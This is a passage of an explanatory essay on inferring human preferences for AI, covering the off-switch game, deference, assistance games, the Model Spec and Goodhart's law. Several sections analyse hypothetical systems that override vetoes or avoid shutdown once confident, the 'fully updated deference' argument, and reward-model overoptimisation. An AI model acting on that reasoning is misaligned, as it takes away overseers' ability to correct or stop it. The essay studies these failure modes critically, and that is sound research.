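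Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. If the human always makes the choice that is best for her, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be positive and could be negative. The advantage is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · *P*(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · *P*(*U* < 0) }.

For the hotel the two terms are 18 and 8, so the advantage is 8.

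The result depends on the robot treating the veto as evidence. Suppose Rob thought Alice would approve at random 60 per cent of the time, whatever the hotel was worth to her. Her veto would then carry no more information about whether the plan was good than a lightning strike that switched Rob off. Proposing would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob would do better to book without asking.

People make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)). Here a higher β means a less reliable human, and her mistakes are most common when little is at stake. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain about *U*, and less reason when she is less reliable. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's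 judgement is poor, so an off switch within the child's reach would be a bad idea. By the same reasoning, a robot has no reason to defer once it has nothing left to learn about what a person wants.

### When deference fails

Neth accepts the theorem but questions whether its assumptions would hold for real machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their reasoning to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can rationally refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. Designers may well want some of this caution. The worst-case rule that kept Rob out of the lava also departs from expected utility, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that a robot using the rule would defer.

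Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth argues that an advanced agent would know this about itself, and that even a small chance of updating wrongly makes it rational to refuse information in some situations. The theorem also assumes that asking is free and doesn't change the person's preferences. Neth sets that complication aside but notes that a system might have an incentive to make Alice's preferences easier to satisfy.

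The condition that matters most for ratings is that Alice's answer must show what she wants. Neth supposes that Rob is more confident this time, with the value of the hotel spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 and proposing is worth 40.5. Now let Alice's answer be wrong with probability ε, because Rob mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. The value of proposing becomes

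0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2 per cent. The same calculation for the original hotel gives 18 − 26ε, which stays above 10 until ε reaches about 31 per cent.

| Value of the hotel to Alice | Book without asking | Propose and accept a veto | Error rate above which Rob books without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |

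Deference is therefore fairly robust when the system is very unsure but fragile when it is confident. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, Rob stops deferring at some level of confidence.

Rob could also listen to Alice without promising to obey. Listening can't lower the expected value of Rob's choice, since Rob can ignore the answer, but Alice can't count on a refusal being respected. If she refuses the hotel, a 2 per cent error rate still leaves about a 16 per cent chance that she wants it. Rob books anyway, because the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss that booking is worth about 2.8 points on average.

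This is reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable, and people do sometimes refuse things they would enjoy. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people from designers' mistakes about what they want, and Neth argues that the right prior is probably as hard to write down as the right reward. The stakes can also be much higher than a hotel bill. Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough in the plan, Rob carries it out without asking.

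Neth's objection refutes the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference. It weakens the case for learning from ratings much less, because a designer who wants a veto to hold can make it binding, like a referendum result. With a 2 per cent error rate, a binding veto lowers Rob's expected value by about a third of a point, a small loss for ensuring that Alice can stop the booking. The system can still treat her ratings and vetoes as evidence when it decides what to propose next.

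### Assistance games in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve these games, which many now call assistance games, only in tiny worlds with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person starts building a house from a plan, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan, with over 20,000 possible actions. The person and the assistant each earn a point for every correct change to the building and lose one for every wrong change.

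A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by keeping the person from building. Their own method separates inference from action. A neural network estimates which block the person wants at each location and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses those estimates to plan the assistant's actions.

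The assistant also needed a model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models. Models that assumed nearly optimal building predicted real players badly and finished houses much too fast. Pure imitation predicted players well but built too slowly, so the team chose a model that combined imitation with planning. With the finished assistant, this simulated builder needed 179 actions per house instead of 245, and the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house.

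Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them, treating the correction as evidence about the whole plan.

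This is good evidence that a machine can plan under uncertainty about a very large number of possible goals. It does not show that the approach beats training on ratings, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they thought would be hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft. They also had the true plan of every house to score the assistant against during training, and there is no equivalent for what a household wants to watch.

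Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for chat models in which one language model would play a user with a written task and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to fool the user, since the user's approval would not be the reward. For programming tasks, the score could come from tests hidden from the user, so the assistant would gain by finding bugs the user had missed. The judge's verdict and the test score would also be indicators.

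### Instructions as evidence in OpenAI's Model Spec

The idea now appears in OpenAI's public rules for its models. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision meant to take models beyond "just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". OpenAI wants its models to understand intentions and values as well, so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. On this view, an instruction is evidence of an intention, and the model should serve that intention.

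Other evidence can also help show what people want. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules because users differ, and it treats their feedback and context as evidence of the style they prefer. A model helping someone compare job offers may consider the preference for predictable hours they mentioned earlier, if it states this assumption and lets them correct it. But it should not infer that someone wants a slanted answer just from what it thinks they would like to hear.

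The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rejects both maximising approval and inferring preferences without checking them. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in cases its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants risks paternalism. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note to the order, rather than ignore the allergy or tell the restaurant without asking, because the answer could change what the model does and a mistake could be serious.

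OpenAI's Spec requires its models to support correction and shutdown, thezvi reports, so OpenAI does not rely on uncertainty to keep them under control. The models' inferences about what people want govern only ordinary help. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

The Spec has to cover cases where a clear instruction conflicts with earlier evidence. If a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, the model should check first. If the user also says the earlier rule no longer applies, the model should order the cake. thezvi thinks people should be able to set rules for themselves that are harder to override, since they may have known best what they wanted when they set them.

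## The case that inference moves the problem into the model

A system that infers preferences still maximises a number. Once a designer has fixed the prior, the observation model and the satisfaction scale, the film assistant has a formula that turns the household's clicks into a score for each film, and it picks the film with the highest score. Sceptics say that this score has become the new target. If the formula is wrong, the assistant will maximise the wrong score as steadily as it would have maximised thumbs-ups.

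Suppose the household wants documentaries but gives 85 per cent of comedies a thumbs-up, where the designer assumed 60 per cent. Its records show a thumbs-up for 34 of 40 comedies. Using the designer's figures, the assistant puts the probability that the household wants documentaries at 0.6 per cent. It predicts that the next comedy will give the household nearly 8 points of satisfaction, but the household gets 3. More clicks of the same kind will make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

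Something similar can happen with chat models. Companies usually train a reward model, which treats each human choice between two responses as a noisy observation of their quality, and then use its score as the target. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on human choices after swapping the winner and loser in some of the pairs. Each model then picked the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and a model trained on the original choices scored the picks. With half the pairs swapped, which leaves only noise, the picks were no better than random. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it got more responses to choose from, because adding responses can never lower the highest score. Anyone watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

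### Behaviour that fits opposite preferences

A better observation model would fix the film assistant, but it is unclear where one would come from. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't supply it. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into behaviour and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation, and looks for a planner and reward function that satisfy *p*(*R*) = π.

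In one of their examples, a poker player named Alice holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, but he has been playing as if he does. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those two cards. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These preferences are exact opposites, but each leads her to call when combined with a suitable way of judging Bob's hand.

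The same thing can be done with any behaviour. If a household always picks comedies, all of these explanations fit:

| What the household wants | How it decides | What it picks |
|---|---|---|
| Comedies score 1, documentaries 0 | Takes the highest-scoring film | Comedy |
| Comedies score −1, documentaries 0 | Takes the lowest-scoring film | Comedy |
| Every film scores 0 | Takes comedies whatever it wants | Comedy |

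The general proof defines a reversed planner −*p* for any planner *p*, where −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the person's behaviour, then −*p*(−*R*) = π as well, so the reversed planner with the reversed reward function fits the behaviour equally well. A planner that ignores its input and always produces π fits with any reward function. Watching the person in more situations would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in all of them.

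When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair. Any pair that fits can generate the policy with one short extra instruction, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy. The kinds of explanation in the table add only a line or two to the policy, so they are about as short as possible. A mirror image adds little more than two minus signs to the original. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's real preferences from their opposites.

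It probably favours the empty explanations over the real one, too. A realistic account of a person has to include much about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step, but it is a conjecture. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair was very short.

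No designer would take the second or third row of the table seriously, but to rule them out, she has to make assumptions about people that are not in the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They infer that people share many of them, because people often agree about what someone else wants.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that *resource rationality*, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and brainpower, might be enough to infer preferences from behaviour. Under this assumption, people are unlikely to work consistently against their own interests, and a choice made after long thought is stronger evidence of what they want than a snap decision. Designers can also assume that one particular behaviour, such as asking never to see a film again, tracks preferences directly.

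### Who writes the observation model

Assumptions like these rule out the mirror image more easily than milder alternatives. A household that gives 85 per cent of comedies a thumbs-up might want comedies and click a little sparingly, or want documentaries and click generously. Either would be sane behaviour. After 400 comedies, the assistant could at least notice that something was wrong, because it would have about 340 thumbs-ups. The designer's figures imply 360 for comedy lovers, with a standard deviation of 6, and 240 for documentary lovers. But the mismatch wouldn't show which kind of household is clicking.

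*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explains that a system can't learn how ratings depend on the reward people intend, even with more data, because that reward never appears in the data. The designer has to specify this dependence, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

A bad likelihood can also make a system too dismissive. If the designer assumed that clicks after eleven at night are random, the household could reject a comedy at midnight every Friday without changing the estimate. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system may ignore correct feedback this way. They also describe a system that instead pursues the reward function that people's feedback would have produced if the system had followed a fixed, harmless policy. It can learn to predict that feedback from observed causes and effects, without a likelihood for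 hidden preferences. But its goal is then whatever the feedback process would have produced, including any flaws, which is much closer to target use.

A designer who maximises thumbs-ups is still assuming that more thumbs-ups mean better evenings, and she has no more evidence for this than the designer who wrote down 60 per cent. But her assumption is not written anywhere in the system, so nobody can change it when it turns out to be wrong.

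Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) puts to Stuart Russell the sceptics' complaint that someone still has to get something right the first time, now the rules for finding people's preferences instead of the preferences themselves. Russell replied that someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head can write a square-root algorithm and prove it correct, and that nobody would say this only postpones the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of Russell's approach, agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves.

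Russell is right that this is progress. But the square-root analogy helps him less than it seems to, because anyone can check a square root by squaring it, and there is no similar check on an inferred preference. A proof that an algorithm finds people's preferences would have to start with a definition of those preferences.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's main objection concerns the off switch. In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure what a person wants does best by letting her veto its plan. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this reason to defer disappears once a system expects to learn by itself what it needs to know.

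The example has a system that considers three possible goals, *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃, and thinks people know which is right. It starts acting on *U*₁ and sees its programmers reach for the off switch, so it rules out *U*₁ and gives the other two a probability of one half each. Suppose its best compromise between them, *c*, would score 5 out of 10 whichever is right. If it shuts down, people will pursue the goal they know to be right and reach *v*₂ or *v*₃, each of which scores 7. Shutting down is better than compromising whenever

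½*U*₂(*c*) + ½*U*₃(*c*) < ½*U*₂(*v*₂) + ½*U*₃(*v*₃),

and here 5 is less than 7. So far this supports Russell, since people can be less capable than the system and still deserve deference because they know the goal.

But the system could also avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could. If this scores 9, it beats shutting down. The system can reason this way before it has finished learning, as long as it expects to finish.

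Designers might try to block this option by making the system believe that it can't learn the answer. Arbital points out that this also undermines the system's reason to defer. The system deferred because it thought people's actions would reflect the right goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching. If nothing it could observe would help, it has no reason to think that people know better, and it acts on the average of the remaining goals as if that average were certain. It would also resist changes to its prior, since a different prior would lead it to pursue something else.

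Expected learning therefore matters more than uncertainty. The forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* suggests measuring it by how far a system expects its beliefs to move, using the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between its later and present beliefs. When the film assistant gave each possibility 50 per cent, it refused to delete the comedies because it expected to find out next week what the household wanted. If it expected to learn nothing more, it would be just as uncertain, but it would delete them to free disk space, because it would show documentaries every Friday and average 6.5 points whether or not it kept them.

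A defender of inference can reply that this system has done nothing wrong. If the right goal is among the three and the system can find it, refusing to shut down gives people a 9 instead of the 7 they would have managed. The refusal is harmful only if the prior left out what people want, and then the prior is at fault. A participant in the same discussion accepts that such a system would prevent people from switching it off, and calls it "aligned but not corrigible", meaning it would do what people want without letting them correct it.

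The trouble with this reply is that the off switch exists to guard against designers' mistakes, which are most likely to be in the prior and the observation model. If designers could be sure that the system would learn the right goal from enough data, they would hardly need the switch. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes the problem worse, because even if the prior includes the right goal, the system can still fail to single it out.

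Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about how bad the errors would be. Russell said that a system could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He added that a goal that was 0.1 per cent off might still give people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone. Yudkowsky answered that, under any learning rule anyone knows how to state, the system would stop looking for evidence while its average goal was still far from what people value. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the main question is whether a system could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

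Nobody has settled this, because it depends on priors and observation models that don't exist yet. It seems safe to conclude only that uncertainty can make a system cautious while it still has a lot to learn, but can't protect people from errors in the assumptions it learns with. The cautious period may be long, and researchers could use it to improve the models. A broad prior makes Russell's worst case less likely, but the example of the 40 comedies shows that a wrong likelihood can produce near-certainty in a wrong answer even when the right answer started at 60 per cent.

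Uncertainty may still be a necessary part of a safe design. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a game in which a person sends a machine signals about their preferences. If the person is only partly rational, the machine stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person wants. Other researchers take different approaches to making machines defer to people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds deference from a small set of separate objectives, including truthfulness and avoiding irreversible harm. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when a system that doesn't try to learn a person's preferences should consult that person.

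### Preferences made in the asking

The arguments so far assume that the household has a preference for the assistant to find. Armstrong questions this in a forum post, *Learning values, or defining them?*, by comparing two other questions. Whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars has an answer, even if nobody ever finds out. Whether Argentina properly beat England at the 1986 World Cup depends on what counts as winning. More investigation wouldn't help, because everyone already knows that Maradona scored with his hand and that the referee allowed the goal.

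Researchers often describe their methods as finding true preferences, as though these already existed. Armstrong thinks they are usually proposing a definition of those preferences. When a method gives strange results, a designer who believes in a hidden true preference will try to make the method converge on it better, while one who knows she is choosing a definition will ask whether it is a good one.

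Armstrong's example in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* is a survey of Americans in 1950. Only 36 per cent agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States when that question came first. The figure was 73 per cent when interviewers first asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer was the real one for someone whose answer depended on the order. Most such people probably cared somewhat about both press freedom and national security, and the first question brought one or the other to mind.

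The film assistant can easily face this problem. The household may ask for comedies after a tiring Friday, then look back over the month on Sunday and wish it had watched more documentaries. Treating Friday's requests as noisy reports of Sunday's view already assumes that Sunday's view is the one that counts. Armstrong makes the same point about drunkenness. Someone has to choose whether to respect what people want when drunk, and that person will probably be sober when choosing.

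Asking can also change what people think. Wu gave 50 participants the usual task of choosing the better of two chatbot responses. On some trials, the next page showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They missed 91 per cent of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer for being "specific and accurate". The missed swaps could just mean that people forget choices they care little about, but Wu also cites earlier experiments in which the swap had lasting effects. People shown the wrong face as their choice went on to prefer it in later choices, and people shown reversed political answers changed how they intended to vote.

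How much this damages inference depends on the preference. Ghafouri and colleagues treat preferences that people construct on the spot as partial evidence. If someone picks response A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, training on that as a weak preference can be reasonable, unless the variation comes from something irrelevant, such as which response appeared first. They suggest checking whether answers stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and whether those answers predict what people do later. Raters can pass the consistency checks and still answer different questions, since one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. But many preferences will pass, and for those the teapot is the better comparison.

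For the rest, a wider prior is not enough. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. The film assistant could easily add a third possibility, that the household has no settled preference, and give it a probability. But to choose a film, it would also need an estimate of how satisfied such a household would be with each one, and the designer would have to decide what satisfaction means for people who don't yet know what they want.

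### Inferring something other than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people have preferences but think preferences are usually the wrong thing to infer. A preference only ranks options, and the ranking comes from a person's reasons and values. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person judges the options by separate values, weighs those values against each other where possible, and then chooses. Suppose one household prefers documentaries because they are informative and another because they are short. Their rankings may match for years and then differ when a three-hour documentary comes out. A system that has learned only the rankings cannot predict which household will want it.

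Sometimes a person can't weigh two options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. That person may prefer neither option, yet not find them equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher income in one country would settle the choice, but it may not. A single utility function can't represent this, because it must score the two options as equal or one as higher. Spreading probability over many such functions doesn't solve the problem.

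They propose instead aligning a system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. They still think matching preferences is adequate for narrow tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another. Picking a film for Friday night seems to be another such task.

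The proposal matters more for systems that serve someone for years, because that person's preferences will change, partly because of what the system offers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, a system that respects people's agency looks the same as one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. A standard for good assistants could be used to distinguish them. If the film assistant slowly taught the household to want whatever was cheapest to stream, it would be a bad assistant even if the household ended up satisfied.

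*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that preferences are the wrong target but doubts that negotiation is the answer, because people with harmful values could negotiate standards that endorse them. It proposes minimum standards that every system must meet, with room for disagreement beyond them. Under either approach, someone still has to find out what standards people would accept, and the evidence will again be what people say and do. Rejecting preferences as the target therefore changes what a system should infer, but the system still needs inference and an observation model.

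### What a posterior adds to a score

If the film assistant only had to choose one film, the sceptics would be right that it only needs to know which film has the highest expected score. A posterior becomes useful when the assistant can do something else, such as ask the household a question, because expected scores alone don't show whether the answer could improve the choice. Suppose a documentary has an expected score of 6.5 and a comedy 5.5. If those scores hold whatever the household wants, asking can't improve the choice. If the same scores are averages over two kinds of household, as in the original example, a truthful answer raises the expected score by 2 points.

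A posterior also depends on how a rating came about. If the designer moved the button so that it appeared right after the funniest scene, both kinds of household would nearly always press it, and the count would go up. An assistant whose observation model included the button's position would learn as little from that click as from a guest's random one, and would have a reason to ask the household the next morning how the evening had been.

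Many systems give up these advantages. Ghafouri and colleagues note that reward models are commonly trained to predict the majority's choice, and the resulting single score doesn't show whether raters disagreed. For a system that then maximises this score, the relabelling charge is almost entirely right. Wu's experiments suggest that such a system also loses a way to detect corrupted data. Swapping 10 per cent of the pairs lowered a reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices by only 0.9 percentage points, which an ordinary audit could easily miss. Statistically comparing several separately trained models did detect the corruption, but companies would have to train the extra models to do this.

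Keeping the whole posterior doesn't help when the error is in something the model treats as certain. For the household that rated comedies generously, the assistant put the probability of wanting documentaries at 0.6 per cent. It calculated that asking would gain about 0.04 points, so even a slight annoyance would stop it from asking. In fact, the answer would have gained 6 points every Friday.

The designer can reduce this risk by including her uncertainty about the click rate in the model. Suppose she had given equal probability to two possibilities, that documentary lovers approve of 60 per cent of comedies or that they approve of 85 per cent. After the same 34 thumbs-ups from 40 comedies, the assistant would put the probability that the household wants documentaries at about 55 per cent. It would play a documentary, and it would value a truthful answer at about 1.8 points. But it would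 learn very little from the household's clicks on comedies, and would have to find out what the household wants in some other way.

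## When the two uses lead to different choices

The film assistant's two rules led to different choices because documentary lovers press thumbs-up for comedies they don't much enjoy. In other cases, the rules may give identical results, or they may rank the same item first but differ on whether to choose it.

### Equal noise

Suppose a streaming service has 1,000 films with one score each. A film's score is its quality plus noise that averages zero. Quality follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve across films, the noise follows one too, and the noise has the same spread for every film. Nobody can influence the scores. The best estimate of a film's quality is then

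E[quality | score] = *m* + *w* × (score − *m*), with *w* = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

where *m* is the average quality and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same formula for the reward models of chat systems. If quality and noise vary equally, *w* is one half, and a film that scores 2 points above average is probably about 1 point better than average. Statisticians call this pull towards the average *shrinkage*. Here it shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so the film with the highest score also has the highest estimated quality, and both uses rank the films alike.

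If the noise in ratings comes only from raters' passing moods, a system designed to get a high next score makes the same estimates as one designed to find quality. The estimates differ when ratings are biased. If a funny last scene lifts every score a film gets, for example, a forecast of the next score includes that lift. If the target is the score already on record, it includes the noise as well. A site that lists films by average rating uses this target, and so does a chat system that picks the response a fixed reward model scores highest.

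### Nine approvals out of ten

One film has 9 approvals from 10 viewers and another has 850 from 1,000. A site that ranks by percentage puts the first film on top, with 90 per cent against 85.

To treat the percentages as evidence, the site needs a prior for approval rates, commonly a Beta distribution. Beta(7, 3) treats every film as if it started with ten ratings, seven of them approvals. The estimate is then (7 + 9) / (10 + 10) = 0.80 for the first film and (7 + 850) / (10 + 1,000), or about 0.85, for the second. This reverses the films' order because ten ratings move the estimate only halfway from the prior average of 0.70 to the raw figure, while a thousand move it almost all the way. Vaeth (2025) proves that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions including the normal, less precise evidence leaves an estimate closer to the prior average.

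A system built to get a thumbs-up from the next viewer would do the same calculation and also choose the second film. Only a system that maximises the displayed percentage would choose the first. The first film still has about a one-in-three chance of being better, so a service that expects many more viewers has a reason to show it to some of them to find out.

The reversal depends on the prior. If films on this service usually get 90 per cent approval, a Beta(9, 1) prior leaves the first film at 0.90 and the second at 0.85, so the original order stands. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tested how a bad prior affects estimates of experiments' effects. When the prior matched the truth, no other method was expected to beat shrinkage. When the analysts assumed an average effect of zero and the true average was larger, shrinkage got worse as the true effects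 grew, while raw estimates got better.

### The optimiser's curse

In the example with 1,000 films, suppose quality and noise each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 4.6. Half of that is luck, so the film's expected quality is only about 2.3. That is still the highest estimate in the set, so both uses rank the film first.

Suppose the household could rewatch an old favourite whose quality it knows to be 3. A system that treats scores as the goal recommends the new film, because 4.6 is more than 3. A system that treats scores as evidence recommends the favourite, because 3 is more than 2.3, and this choice will be right about five times in six.

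Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because picking the highest favours items whose errors happened to be positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If the system chooses item A for its high estimate and the truly best item is B, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. A's error (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as B's. Since B's error averages zero, A's estimate is on average too high or, at best, right.

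The effect grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through Smith and Winkler's example of options that are all worth exactly zero. With three options, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten it is too high by 1.54. The effect shrinks when some options really are better than others, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For options worth −1, 0 and 1, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54, even though the best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time.

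Errors do less harm when they affect all the options equally. A household in a generous mood may add a point to every new film's score, which doesn't change how the new films rank against each other but can still distort their comparison with the old favourite.

Whether this matters depends on what the system has to decide. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies companies that test several versions of something and adopt the one with the best average. It separates two errors in the winner's estimate, which are its distance above the winner's true value and its distance above the true value of the best option. The first minus the second is the regret, the value lost by not picking the best option. The best of the 1,000 films has an expected quality of about 3.24, so the two errors are 2.29 and 1.34, and the regret is 0.95.

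Regret depends only on which item the system picks. If the service must show one of the 1,000 films, correcting the scores doesn't change its choice, because the same film stays on top. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, uncorrected averages worked best for choosing an option. Corrections were useful for predicting how well the winner would do, which matters when a company has to decide whether switching is worth the cost. Even then, a correction can make the estimate so variable that the company can no longer tell whether the winner beats its current version.

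Smith and Winkler recommend choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. An option's posterior mean is its average true value given the data, so picking the highest one does not bias it upward. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities.

The scores themselves can supply some of the numbers needed for a prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar paper published a year later. It estimates the prior from the whole collection of items. The 1,000 film scores would have a variance close to 2, and if repeated ratings of the same films showed that noise accounts for 1, quality would account for the other 1. That quality figure would still include the lift from a funny last scene.

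Ben-Haim discusses an alternative that needs no prior. The planner sets the lowest acceptable result, then picks the option whose estimate could be off by the most standard errors without the result falling below that minimum. For the two films with thumbs-up counts, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points for the film with ten ratings and 1.1 for the film with 1,000. The film with 1,000 is the safer choice for anyone who would accept an approval rate below about 84 per cent, but anyone who needs a higher rate would do better to gamble on the film with ten.

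### Goodhart's law and very large errors

The optimiser's curse is a mild case of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

If the noise is normally distributed, the highest score is a poor forecast of a film's quality, but the top-scoring film is still the best choice. Its expected quality also keeps rising as the service adds films, from 1.1 with ten films to 2.3 with a thousand and 3.4 with a million.

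This changes if a few scores contain very large errors. Suppose a fault in the app makes the noise ten times as large for 1 per cent of the films, and the service doesn't know which ones. The other films have the same noise as before.

| Score | Chance that the fault affected it | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 39% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.3 |
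| 8 | over 99.9% | 0.1 |

A score of 8 could come from an extraordinary film with extraordinary luck, each contributing about 4 points. That combination is so rare that a single large error on an ordinary film is a far more likely explanation. Expected quality therefore rises with the score up to about 4.3 and then falls.

If the service takes the highest score, searching more films now leads to a worse pick. The top scorer of ten films has an expected quality of about 1.0, and the top scorer of a thousand about 0.2, because a thousand films usually include about ten faulty scores and one of them nearly always comes first. A service that treats the scores as evidence would pass over the 8s and pick a film that scored around 4, with an expected quality of about 1.9. It can do this only if its observation model allows for the fault. If the model assumed ordinary noise everywhere, the service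 would estimate the quality of the film that scored 8 at 4 and choose it with confidence.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the general case. They treat a measure as the true goal plus an independent error and ask how the goal changes as people select a smaller and smaller fraction of top scorers. The goal keeps improving if the errors are normally distributed. Power-law errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a normal curve. With these errors, if the goal has an upper limit, selecting harder improves it at first but later lowers it to the level of a random choice.

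A very high score remains an excellent sign if exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error. If exceptional error is much more common, even a high correlation between score and quality gives little protection against choosing badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough guide that, with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

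Errors may also depend on quality, as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) allows. In one of its examples, errors tend to be larger when quality is low and, perhaps surprisingly, expected quality falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which errors average zero at every level of quality but very large ones are most common for very bad outcomes. Raising the score without limit then makes the expected outcome arbitrarily bad.

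A measure that passes every test at moderate scores can still fail at the extreme scores that strong optimisation produces. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents whose behaviour improves as they optimise a stand-in for the true reward, then gets worse past some threshold. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also reports that true scores fell as the reward model's scores rose. Simple independent noise of the kind in the paper's formula could not produce that fall.

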